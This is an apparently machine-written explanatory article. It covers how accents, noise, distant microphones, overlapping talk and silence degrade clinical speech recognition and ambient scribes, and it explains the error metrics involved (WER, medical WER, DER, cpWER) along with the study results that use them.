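# How accents, language mixing, overlapping talk and noise affect speech AI in clinical settings

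## How speech AI turns a clinical encounter into text, and how its errors are counted

Speech AI is software that transcribes, translates or summarises what people say. Clinicians use it mainly to write their records. In dictation, a clinician speaks the note into a microphone and the software types it. An ambient scribe records everyone who speaks during the visit and drafts the clinical note from the conversation. Both depend on automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns recorded speech into written words.

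Speech AI appeals to clinicians because it could save them time. Primary care physicians spend nearly six hours of an 11.4-hour working day on electronic records, according to figures cited in *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of 32 studies (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026). But speech AI also adds a new source of error to the medical record. Background noise, people talking at once, accents and switches between languages can all make recognition worse in different ways, though they affect the same chain of software.

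### From microphone to draft note

Suppose an ambient scribe is recording when a nurse tells a physician, "She denies chest pain at rest," which is clinical shorthand for the patient saying she has no such pain. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review for clinicians, describes what happens next. The microphone turns the sound into a varying electrical signal. The device measures the height of that signal thousands of times a second and stores the measurements as numbers. Every later step works from those numbers, which don't capture a nod, a finger pointing at the left knee or a word too faint for the microphone.

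Most recognisers then condense the numbers into sound features. In *Right Label Context in End-to-End Training of Time-Synchronous ASR Models*, Raissi, Schlüter and Ney (2025) cut the signal into 25-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. They describe each window with 40 or 50 numbers that measure the sound's energy in different frequency bands. If the nurse's sentence lasts two seconds, it becomes about 200 windows, and the recogniser has to find the words that best account for them.

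A transcript of a visit also needs to show who said what. Diarization works out who spoke when by separating speech from silence and other sounds and grouping the stretches that seem to come from one voice. A further step labels each voice with a role, such as "clinician" or "patient". Kuhn points out that if the roles are wrong, a transcript can have every word right and still record a clinician's question as the patient's statement. Nix, James and colleagues (2026) note in *Symphony for Speech-to-Text* that giving each person a separate microphone channel removes the need to infer who is speaking. The paper comes from Corti, which sells medical speech recognition.

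The labelled transcript then goes to a large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model also receives instructions about the format of the note, and it writes the draft piece by piece. Under "history" it might write "Denies chest pain at rest". The clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft, and is responsible for it.

Engineers call such a chain of separate models a cascade. Each model works only on the output of the one before. If the recogniser wrongly writes "she has chest pain at rest", the note-writing model has no audio to check this against and will turn the error into a well-formed line of the history. Alabbad and Alhoshan (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, warn that the language model can amplify recognition mistakes in this way, and it can also add its own errors.

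### Sound evidence and word expectations

Many English phrases sound nearly alike, so the sound by itself rarely settles what someone said. A recogniser combines it with expectations about which words are likely to occur together. Bayes's rule gives the combination:

$$P(\text{words} \mid \text{sound}) \propto P(\text{sound} \mid \text{words}) \times P(\text{words})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate string of words accounts for the sound. The second measures how likely that string is before any sound arrives. (The full rule also divides by the probability of the sound, but that is the same for every candidate and does not affect which one wins.)

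This example uses invented numbers to show how expectation and sound trade off. A clinician says "fifteen milligrams" of a drug whose usual dose is fifty, and expectation alone makes "fifty" four times as likely as "fifteen". In a quiet room, the sound fits "fifteen" twenty times better than "fifty". Multiplying the two factors gives 20 × 1 for "fifteen" and 1 × 4 for "fifty", a ratio of five to one, so the software writes "fifteen". If a trolley rattles past and the sound fits "fifteen" only twice as well, the products are 2 × 1 and 1 × 4. The software then writes "fifty", because the evidence from the sound is too weak to outweigh the same expectation.

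Unfamiliar pronunciation has the same effect as weak sound. If the training data included few speakers with a given accent, the system models their pronunciation of "fifteen" poorly, and the first factor is much the same for both candidates even on a perfect recording. If the sound favours neither candidate, the system outputs the one it rated more likely before processing the sound.

Older recognisers kept the two factors in separate parts, an acoustic model and a language model. Modern end-to-end models, as Raissi and colleagues explain, learn both together in one network, from recordings paired with transcripts. The expectations are still in there. *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) describes how such a network absorbs an internal language model that mirrors its training text, and how to estimate it: set the network's acoustic input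 to zero and see which words it still predicts. Engineers can then correct for it when they score a candidate:

$$\log P(\text{words} \mid \text{sound}) + \lambda_E \log P_{\text{external}}(\text{words}) - \lambda_I \log P_{\text{internal}}(\text{words})$$

The last term subtracts the word patterns learned from the old training text, the middle term adds those from an outside language model (such as one built from clinical text), and the two λs set the weight of each term.

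Current recognisers differ in how much they rely on learned patterns of which words are likely to occur together. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three designs. Wav2Vec2 maps sound to letters without a language model. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open recogniser, learned its word patterns from the transcripts of 680,000 hours of audio. The newest recognisers feed the sound into an existing large language model, which learned its patterns from text that was not necessarily spoken.

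Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) put a number on the balance in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, published in October 2026. They took real recordings of talks, meetings and audiobooks (none of them clinical), replaced the sound of one word or short phrase with silence, and measured how far the model's probability for the missing word fell. For a single word the score is

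$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \log \frac{p(b_t \mid b_{<t},\, x)}{p(b_t \mid b_{<t},\, \tilde{x})}$$

where the $b_t$ are the $K$ pieces of the word, $x$ is the original recording and $\tilde{x}$ the silenced one. The researchers counted a word as weakly dependent on its own sound if removing that sound cut its probability by no more than half. Across six current recognisers, Whisper among them, 33% to 49% of the correctly recognised single words were of this kind. When the systems transcribed the silenced recordings, they still wrote 69% to 96% of the weakly dependent targets, though the sound was gone.

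The models may not have been purely guessing these words, since the sounds around a word can carry traces of it. But the share of weakly dependent words had no visible relation to accuracy. Granite Speech 4.1 made the fewest errors of the six and had the second-highest share. A good score on clean speech can therefore come partly from predicting likely words. Prediction helps least where an accurate clinical record most depends on the actual sound, such as an unusual dose or a symptom that the patient turns out not to have.

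Expectations about which words fit the sentence usually help. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) observes that they help people too, since a listener who cannot make out a word also falls back on the one that fits. *NLE* (2026), which describes a faster recogniser design, says that large language models improve accuracy in difficult acoustic conditions and on rare words, but can also produce plausible, incorrect text when the sound is weak or ambiguous. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists unrequested translation, repetition and the loss of whole passages as errors that can occur when expectations override the sound.

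Speech AI differs from a human typist in how it handles speech that cannot be made out reliably. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (November 2026), Harrington, Wormald and Buckley ran CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, on spontaneous speech from thirteen young British men in a quiet room. The researchers could not make out 69 stretches of the recordings. The software wrote words for 57 of them and skipped the other twelve without marking a gap. It also tidied the speakers' grammar. When one man broke off and started again, "I don't know- pop culture is-", the software wrote "I don't know what pop culture is".

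### Counting wrong words

The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate (WER). A person writes out the correct transcript, and a program finds the smallest number of changes that separate it from the machine's version:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ counts substituted words, $D$ deleted words, $I$ inserted words, and $N$ the words in the correct transcript. The nurse's sentence, "she denies chest pain at rest", has six words. Two different mistakes give it the same score:

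| Machine transcript | Error | WER | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| she has chest pain at rest | one substitution ("has" for "denies") | 1/6 = 16.7% | reversed |
| she denies a chest pain at rest | one insertion ("a") | 1/6 = 16.7% | unchanged |

WER counts both as one wrong word in six. It can also exceed 100%, because added words count as errors but the total is divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a patient says "no" and the software writes "thank you", that is one substitution and one insertion over one word, or 200%. Formatting also affects WER. "Fifty milligrams" against "50 mg" is two errors out of two words unless the program first converts both to one form, so WER figures from studies with different conversion rules are not comparable.

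In *WER is Unaware* (November 2025), Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues had two clinicians compare 298 faulty machine transcripts of patients' utterances with what the patients had said. The clinicians rated the errors' effect on their understanding of the patient's condition as none, minimal or significant. Google Chirp had transcribed 123 of the utterances, from real telephone calls with patients after cataract surgery, and Deepgram Nova-3 had transcribed the other 175, from mock primary-care consultations. WER tracked the ratings poorly. Scores that compare the meaning of two texts did somewhat better, but not well enough to rely on.

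The conclusion is limited by the sample, because the researchers left out perfect transcripts and deliberately added bad ones, so that on average half the words in an utterance were wrong. They showed that WER does not distinguish harmful from harmless errors among badly transcribed utterances, but this does not establish that a system with a WER of 25% is as safe as one at 5%. The clinicians also had difficulty making this distinction, and gave the same rating in 79% of cases before they discussed their disagreements.

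An obvious repair is to count only the words that matter clinically. A medical word error rate does this:

$$\text{medical WER} = \frac{S_{\text{med}} + D_{\text{med}} + I_{\text{med}}}{N_{\text{med}}}$$

where every count covers only words on a list of clinical terms. The result depends on the list. If it contains "chest" and "pain" but not "denies", the transcript that reverses the nurse's meaning has a medical WER of 0%. If it contains "denies" as well, the same transcript scores one error in three terms, or 33.3%. Negations, pronouns and "left" or "right" are ordinary words, and a list built from diagnoses and drug names can miss all of them.

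Some studies split the medical errors in two. Nix and colleagues report recall, the share of spoken medical terms that the system got right, and precision, the share of the medical terms in its output that somebody had in fact said:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

$TP$ is the number of terms the system got right, $FN$ the number of spoken terms it missed or replaced, and $FP$ the number of terms it wrote that nobody said. Recall needs to be read alongside precision because software biased toward medical language can reach high recall by writing drug names too readily, and the resulting false positives lower only precision.

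### Training data and the clinic

A recogniser learns from its training data both what speech sounds like and what people tend to say, and a clinic can differ from that data in both respects. Wav2Vec2-large learned from 960 hours of audiobooks. In tests that Ginjala and colleagues published in April 2026, its WER was 1.79% on other audiobooks and 32.15% on sentences that American volunteers had read aloud into mobile devices. The rate rose eighteen-fold even though the recordings involved no medicine, second speaker or spontaneous speech. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a newer recogniser with a large language model inside, was less affected, but its WER still roughly tripled between the same two sets, from 1.60% to 4.73%.

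Clinical systems often start from general-purpose models. Ten of the 19 studies in Alabbad and Alhoshan's review used Whisper as the recogniser, which was trained on broad, multilingual audio rather than medical audio. Developers can fine-tune a model by training it further on recordings from the setting where they plan to use it.

Specialised systems can do worse on speech outside their specialty. In tests by Nix and colleagues from May 2026, Google's medical recogniser had a WER of 40.0% on everyday English sentences from volunteers, compared with 11% to 14% for general-purpose systems. Dragon Medical One, a dictation product that many hospitals use, had a WER of only 5.7% on a set of dictated notes, but it inserted medical terms where nobody had spoken any. It did much worse on a recorded conversation about breast cancer, where it transcribed "since spread to other parts of my body" as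 "since bad to nobody". Corti, which chose these examples, sells a competing product, so the selection deserves some suspicion. But the mechanism follows from Bayes's rule, since a system that assigns a high prior probability to dictation is more likely to produce text that resembles it, even when the speaker said something else.

### One clinician, a quiet room

The most favourable case for clinical speech recognition is one clinician reading prepared text aloud with nobody interrupting. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of this case. One of the researchers read out 100 published surgical case reports, averaging 329 words, and eight systems transcribed the recordings, producing 800 transcripts. Two reviewers looked for errors that change the clinical meaning,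 could affect the patient's care, and do not stand out to a reader. The medical word error rate (WER) in the table uses the terms of SNOMED CT, an international clinical vocabulary.

| System | Median WER | Median medical WER | Transcripts with at least one clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe, then GPT-5 correction | 4.1% | 3.6% | 30% |
| Heidi Health | 5.4% | 5.7% | 54% |
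| GPT-4o Transcribe | 9.3% | 19.4% | 53% |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 9.3% | 13.1% | 48% |
| Tortus | 11.5% | 19.4% | 62% |
| Whisper | 11.7% | 21.5% | 44% |
| Dragon Medical One | 12.8% | 10.7% | 68% |
| Amazon Medical Transcribe | 14.9% | 24.0% | 68% |

Even here, the best system put a clinically significant error into nearly a third of its transcripts. WER also poorly predicts how the systems rank in the last column. Heidi Health made fewer than half as many word errors as Whisper, but more of its transcripts contained a clinically significant one. The margins of error for those two shares overlap, so their order could be due to chance, but halving the WER plainly did not halve the share of transcripts with a clinically significant error.

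The errors are what one would expect from systems that weigh the sound of speech against which words are likely. Heidi Health wrote "hyperthyroidism" for "hypothyroidism". Tortus changed a creatinine of 0.57 to 9.57. Amazon's system wrote "no metastases" where the surgeon had reported "nodal metastasis", and Whisper changed 50 micrograms of fentanyl to 15 mg. All of these errors would look ordinary in a clinical record. Investigations and laboratory results accounted for 30% of the significant errors, the largest share. The reviewers judged 53 of the 849 capable of causing severe harm or death if somebody acted on them, and 21 of those 53 concerned a drug or its dose.

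GPT-5 corrected GPT-4o's transcript without the audio, so it could rely only on which words were likely. This was enough to change the non-existent "flucocytosine" to "flucloxacillin", the right antibiotic for the infection in the report, but not to change "6%" back to "60%", since both figures were plausible. The correction step removed 51 of 89 significant errors, left 38 and introduced four new ones, including "malignant" for "malformation". GPT-5 may also have had an unfair advantage, because the case reports were public and could have been in its training data.

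The study's error rates are a lower bound, as O'Kane and colleagues acknowledge, because a busy clinic adds other accents, other speakers, interruptions and noise. The rates also cover transcripts, not finished notes, and they depend heavily on the counting rules. Dragon Medical One's median WER is 12.8% when capitals, punctuation, numbers and units are standardised first, and 30.4% when they are not.

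### Conversation, and who said what

A clinician who is dictating knows that software is transcribing, speaks close to the microphone and mostly finishes sentences, but people in conversation do none of this reliably. According to Harrington and colleagues, the top systems on a public leaderboard have error rates of about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech. Their explanation, which fits the two-factor account, is that small words shrink in relaxed speech, and a pronoun is often no more than a single unstressed vowel. This gives the recogniser little sound to work with. Pronouns were the words it most often got wrong, as when it transcribed "both of us" as "both of you".

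Clinical studies suggest the same. A review by Atiku and colleagues found WERs of 7.4% in dictated notes and about 25% in mental health settings, but the studies used different systems over many years, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone. The review also lists 71% as the WER for emergency department notes, but its introduction gives 71% as the share of emergency notes with at least one error, which is almost certainly the correct interpretation.

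With more than one speaker, the words can be right and their owner wrong, and plain WER does not register that. The diarization error rate (DER) measures the labelling by time:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{T_{\text{missed}} + T_{\text{false}} + T_{\text{wrong speaker}}}{T_{\text{speech}}}$$

Diarization error rate (DER) adds up the seconds of speech that the system missed, the seconds where it reported speech and there was none, and the seconds it assigned to the wrong person, then divides by the total seconds of speech. In a visit with 600 seconds of speech, 12 missed, 6 false and 30 misattributed seconds give 48/600, or 8%. Because DER weights errors by duration, a patient's "no" that lasts a third of a second and is assigned to the wrong speaker adds about 0.06 percentage points in that visit.

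A speaker-attributed word error rate combines the two kinds of mistake. von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) set out the main versions in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*. The commonest, cpWER, joins up everything each person said, does the same for each speaker label in the machine's output, and compares the two sets under whichever pairing of people and labels gives the fewest errors:

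$$\text{cpWER} = \min_{\pi} \frac{\sum_k \left(S_k + D_k + I_k\right)}{\sum_k N_k}$$

where $\pi$ is a pairing, $k$ runs over the speakers, and the errors for speaker $k$ come from comparing that person's words with those under the paired label. Say a doctor asks "any chest pain at rest" and the patient answers "no", and the software recognises all six words but puts the "no" under the doctor's label. Plain WER is 0%. In cpWER the patient has lost a word and the doctor has gained one, so a single wrong label counts as a deletion plus an insertion, 2/6 or 33.3%.

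A stricter version, tcpWER, also refuses to match words that lie further apart in time than a set tolerance. Without that limit, a word the system missed in the second minute of a visit can pair up with the same word, wrongly inserted, in the ninth, and both mistakes disappear from the count. (Speech that mixes languages needs further measures again.)

Because cpWER can match speaker labels in any order, it does not count an error when the software swaps "doctor" and "patient" for the whole visit. An otherwise correct transcript still gets a perfect score, but the note-writing model receives a version that attributes the patient's chest pain to the doctor.

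## Background noise, distant microphones and text that nobody said

A speech recogniser makes mistakes even when one person reads aloud in a quiet room, and most clinical rooms are not quiet. Ventilation hums, monitors beep, somebody talks behind the next curtain, and the microphone may be on a desk two metres from the patient. These conditions make the speech less clear in the recording, so the recogniser relies more on which words are likely based on its training.

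### How noise, distance and echo degrade speech

A microphone picks up the sum of every sound that reaches it. The recogniser then works from the energy in each frequency band over short windows of time. When the noise in a band has more energy than the speech, the value for that band mostly reflects the noise. Engineers call this masking, and it removes faint sounds first. Consonants such as "f", "t" and "k" are quieter and shorter than vowels, which carry most of the power in speech, yet one consonant may be the only difference between two words.

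The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels (dB):

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}\right)$$

At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 3 dB it has about twice the power. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at −2 dB the noise has about 1.6 times the power of the speech.

The SNR falls quickly as the microphone moves away from the speaker. In open space, doubling the distance from the speaker's mouth cuts the power of the speech reaching the microphone to a quarter, a loss of 6 dB, while noise that fills the room stays about the same. A microphone with an SNR of 10 dB at half a metre from the patient would have an SNR of about −2 dB at two metres.

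Indoors the loss is smaller because walls and hard floors reflect speech back to the microphone. But the reflections arrive tens or hundreds of milliseconds late, so each 25-millisecond window also contains echoes of earlier sounds, and the echo of a loud vowel can cover the quiet consonant after it. A standard SNR calculation can miss this blurring because the echo is itself speech. SNR is also an average, so an alarm that covers one word, such as a dose, hardly changes the SNR of a ten-minute recording.

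### What each step of noise costs

Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025), in *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, varied the noise and kept everything else fixed. They had a speech synthesiser read 99 invented German emergency dialogues, then mixed each one with four noises (indoor chatter, road traffic, a large, crowded indoor space such as a train station, and the inside of an ambulance), each at five levels. Six recognisers transcribed the resulting 1,980 recordings: recapp, a commercial Swiss system run in March 2025; three versions of Whisper v3; and two open German-language models, Vosk and RescueSpeech.

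The table gives the rise in error rates over the quietest condition, in percentage points, averaged over all systems and noises.

| Approximate SNR | Speech power ÷ noise power | Rise in WER | Rise in medical WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 dB | 63 | baseline | baseline |
| 13 dB | 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 dB | 6.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 dB | 2.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| −2 dB | 0.63 | 19.6 | 16.7 |

Added word errors seem to accelerate steadily as noise increases, although Moser and colleagues call 3 dB a tipping point. Each 5 dB drop in SNR means roughly three times the noise power, and it multiplies the added word errors by three to four and a half. Noise reduces accuracy only slightly in a room at 8 dB, but if the noise power doubles twice, the SNR falls to 2 dB and the loss of accuracy is already substantial.

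The choice of system mattered even more than the noise. The recapp system had the lowest WER, with Whisper v3 Turbo within 2.6 points. RescueSpeech's WER was 51.8 points higher than recapp's, although its developers had fine-tuned it on German rescue dialogues. Recapp and RescueSpeech were both based on Whisper, but RescueSpeech was trained further on about 1.6 hours of recordings and recapp on several thousand hours across many dialects.

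Synthetic voices don't gasp, slur or hesitate, and they don't change with pain or fear. They also don't get louder when an engine starts, as people's voices do. Adding noise to a finished recording leaves out the echo of the patient's own voice and the faults of a cheap microphone. Moser and colleagues expect distressed patients and poor microphones to raise error rates, but they add that artificial speech may itself be harder to recognize for systems trained on natural speech. The table is therefore better evidence of how errors grow with noise than of the error rate in a real ambulance.

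### Why the kind of noise matters

In the German test, noise from the crowded indoor space raised WER by 7.9 points more than traffic noise did. Ambulance noise added 1.9 points and chatter only 0.7. With the crowd noise, the recognisers turned "intravenous" into "intranasal" and "oxygen mask" into "oxygen mass", while chatter mostly caused trivial changes such as an extra "the". Moser and colleagues suggest that noise from a crowded hall is denser in time and frequency. Denser noise leaves fewer gaps where the speech is clear.

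The figure for chatter compares it with traffic, so a small figure means that chatter did about as much damage as traffic, not that it was harmless.

Background voices cause far more transcription errors than other background noise. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added noise to 272 English consultations between clinicians and actors and transcribed them with Whisper large-v3. WER was 16.5% on the original recordings. Office, cafeteria and traffic noise at 5 dB raised it to 20.6%. Recorded speech at the same level raised it to 54.7%, and words that neither the patient nor the clinician had said rose from 3.0% to 14.6% of the length of the correct transcript.

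The two results may be compatible. A restaurant crowd blends into a murmur with few recognisable words, and the similar cafeteria noise in the English test also had little effect. A clear background voice contains real speech sounds, and software has no simple way to tell that they come from outside the visit. Neither study tested this explanation. Overlapping talk between people in the visit is a different problem, because both voices belong in the record.

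WER also understated the damage from the milder noise. At 5 dB it rose by only four points, but the share of consultations in which the transcript got a negation wrong for at least one clinical finding rose from 19% to 40%. One patient said, "I don't see that larger circular rash," and the transcript of a noisy version of the recording dropped the "don't".

### Distant microphones and the newest systems

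Current systems remain vulnerable. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven live transcription systems between 1 October and 5 November 2026. Part of the test used 100 audiobook sentences from an existing collection, whose makers had played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a distant microphone. Unlike the German mixtures, these recordings contain real echo, but they include no medical or spontaneous speech. The researchers' company makes dictation software. The table gives the WER for nine of the systems.

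| System | Original recording | Distant microphone | Distant, with television | Distant, with several people talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom Scribe | 2.3% | 7.7% | 10.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.3% | 10.5% | 16.3% | 50.9% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 2.3% | 4.8% | 13.2% | 59.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2.1% | 4.2% | 17.7% | 62.5% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.8% | 4.6% | 19.4% | 66.6% |
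| Meta Muse Voice Transcribe | 2.4% | 6.5% | 25.6% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 2.5% | 5.1% | 24.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 3.2% | 8.0% | 29.0% | 85.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 4.3% | 10.1% | 50.4% | 94.9% |

Results in the first column barely predict those in the last. Distance alone raised most systems' error rates by a few points. With several people talking in the background, even the best system got more than a third of the words wrong, and most of the errors were missing words. GPT-Live-Transcribe left out 78% of what the reader said. Gemini returned nothing within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips, which accounts for most of its error rate.

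These systems rarely transcribed the background talk, whereas Whisper added many words in the acted consultations. The tests used different recordings, noise levels and ways of running the models, so they don't support a general rule about how background voices affect a transcript. But they show that a vendor's accuracy figure for clear speech is a poor guide to accuracy in a shared bay or a room with a television on.

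Results also go out of date quickly. *AHELM* (2025) compared AI models that accept audio. On a noisy-speech benchmark, OpenAI's October 2024 preview of GPT-4o Audio had a WER of 82.2%, and its preview from two months later had 45.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 3.9%, and a pipeline built on OpenAI's dedicated transcriber, GPT-4o Transcribe, had 4.7%.

### Ambulance simulations and real meetings

Recordings of people at work are more realistic than mixtures, but they make it harder to tell what caused an error. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Automatic Speech Recognition Technology in Emergency Medicine Settings* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested four speech recognition engines on 40 recordings of training exercises in a mock ambulance. Working emergency clinicians treated mannequins of sick children, a distraught parent added to the noise, and a single microphone picked up between four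 and eight speakers. The researchers chose the engines in April 2023, so the scores are for an earlier generation of software.

They checked how well each transcript preserved the information for 23 fields of the emergency record. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect score is 1.

| Field (number of mentions) | Google medical conversation model | OpenAI Whisper | Amazon Transcribe Medical | Microsoft Azure |
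|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies (21) | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Blood pressure (158) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Medication (457) | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Pupils (11) | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Airway (14) | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Average of all 23 fields | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Medication was the most frequent field and one of the worst. "Good chest rise", which describes a patient who is getting air, became "good chest wise", and "hypoglycemia" became "hyperglycemia", which calls for the opposite treatment. Luo and colleagues attribute errors in the airway and pupil fields to noise and to how loudly people spoke. They had no quiet version of the same exercises, so the study can't separate noise from distance, overlapping talk and unfamiliar terms. (The paper also prints WERs of 2.44 to 4.54. As percentages these are far too good to fit the field scores,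 and as fractions they would mean at least 244%, so they are best ignored.)

Real clinical recordings are rare in this research. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (August 2026) describes a speech recogniser for meetings where specialists plan breast cancer treatment. After tuning, its word error rate was 36% on audio that the developers had altered for testing, and 49% and 21% on two real meetings. Two meetings are too few for a reliable average, but they show that the system can do much better or much worse in real use than it did on the altered audio.

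The SNR of a real recording is also unknown, because the speech and the noise aren't available separately. *Development and multi-center evaluation of domain-adapted speech recognition for human-AI teaming* (2026) tested a recogniser during endoscopies at five centres and had to estimate relative noise from the statistics of the waveform. A hospital would have the same difficulty matching one of its rooms to a row of the German table.

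### Cleaning the audio can make recognition worse

Removing the noise before recognition sounds like an obvious remedy. In December 2025, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, tested it with MetricGAN+, a widely used denoiser. The software cuts a recording into short windows and frequency bands, and turns down the ones that look like noise:

$$\hat{S}[n,k] = M[n,k] \cdot |X[n,k]|$$

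Here $|X[n,k]|$ is the strength of the recording in window $n$ and band $k$, $M[n,k]$ is the factor the denoiser computes for it, and $\hat{S}[n,k]$ is the cleaned strength. A final step turns the result back into sound.

The researchers work for EkaCare, an Indian company that sells an ambient scribe. Its employees acted out 500 consultations, mainly in English. The team used four recognisers to transcribe the original recordings and nine noisy versions of each, with and without denoising. Denoising made the results worse in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition. The figures below are semantic WERs for continuous hospital noise at 10 dB, calculated after the researchers converted numbers, units and contractions to one form.

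| Recogniser | Noisy audio | After denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.82% | 25.83% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet | 10.86% | 16.79% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.34% | 12.32% |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.22% | 9.24% |

Whisper's error rate was 6.54% with barely audible hospital noise, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 50 dB. Louder noise, at 10 dB, raised it by 2.3 percentage points, and denoising the audio added another 17. The increase was larger still with a loud, steady hiss, where Gemini's error rate went from 11.2% to 57.8%. Even on the original recordings, with no added noise, denoising raised error rates by 1.3 to 3.2 points.

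Chondhekar and colleagues offer two explanations. First, modern recognisers can already cope with ordinary noise because they were trained on large amounts of noisy audio, and the denoiser may delete faint detail that they use. Second, the denoiser may leave smears and abrupt breaks that people barely notice but that never occur in natural speech. Both explanations fit how MetricGAN+ was trained, which was to raise scores for how good speech sounds to a listener. The experiment did not distinguish between them.

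Parrotlet-a had the lowest error rate in every condition, but that ranking is suspect because EkaCare made the model and the recordings were of its own staff. The finding that denoising raised error rates is more credible, because it also held for the three outside models. However, the study tested only one denoiser and no recordings in which the noise was louder than the speech. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) reports that a newer tool, SAM-Audio, also raised Whisper's WER on most Bengali and English recordings. Despite these results, a denoiser trained to help a recogniser, or a microphone array that favours sound from one direction, might still help.

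A clinic may be denoising its audio without knowing it. Chondhekar and colleagues point out that laptop operating systems often suppress noise by default before the audio reaches a speech recogniser.

### How silence and noise produce invented text

The software sometimes writes fluent sentences where nobody spoke. The 2024 study *Careless Whisper* made this widely known. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) recounts that the study used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these invented passages, 38% had harmful content, such as descriptions of violence. Whisper invented text more often for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

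Pauses matter because, without speech in the audio, Whisper relies on its learned word patterns. It could leave the silence blank only by ending the text at once, which it seldom does. Instead, it often writes a stock phrase from online video, such as "Thank you for watching."

A clinical visit has many pauses in speech, while the clinician types, washes their hands or listens to a chest. Speech recognition can invent text during these pauses, and noise around speech can have the same effect. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes an experiment with 80 short recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly on their own. The researchers added other sounds before, after or on top of the speech, in 416,000 combinations, because they had found that doing so produced many invented passages. Jiang and colleagues added noise to acted consultations,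 and one transcript contained an error that would matter in a medical record. After a patient described a dull ache in the right ankle, the transcript continued, "Have you noticed blood in your stool at all? I take Metformin." The patient had not mentioned metformin, which is a diabetes drug.

Published rates of invented text vary widely, even for one model. For Whisper large-v3 on audio without speech, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites 40.3% from a 2025 study, while Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). Zolkepli found words in the transcripts of 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a stray full stop counts as text, both of Zolkepli's figures become 100%. The kind of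 sound and the definition of "text" explain much of the variation.

All of these tests use clips chosen because they contain no speech, so they give little indication of how often the problem would occur in a clinic. Zolkepli's search of larger collections gives a better indication, though it counted only the most obvious failures, such as a word repeated six times or text where a speech detector found no speech. Whisper failed in this way on 54.7% of clips from noisy online videos, 2.9% of clips from meetings with distant microphones, and 0.01% of clips from carefully edited read speech, so a test on clean read speech would have missed the problem almost entirely. Of these recordings, the meetings are most like a consultation.

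### What newer systems do with silence

In the October 2026 tests by Mansoor and colleagues, two recent OpenAI recognisers, GPT-Live-Transcribe and the live version of Whisper, produced no text from ten clips without speech. Whisper-1, OpenAI's older service for uploaded files, produced text from all ten. The difference is large, but ten clips are too few to show that the newer recognisers never invent text.

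General audio models can still invent speech. In one example, *HalluAudio* (April 2026) asked eleven models what the speaker says in a clip with no intelligible speech. GPT-4o Audio produced a sentence about rising tuition costs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie." Only Step-Audio-2-Mini correctly reported white noise. One example gives no error rate, and the question wrongly implies that somebody is speaking, which may encourage models to invent an answer. A scribe that prompts a model to summarise "the patient's answer" could introduce the same false assumption if the patient didn't answer.

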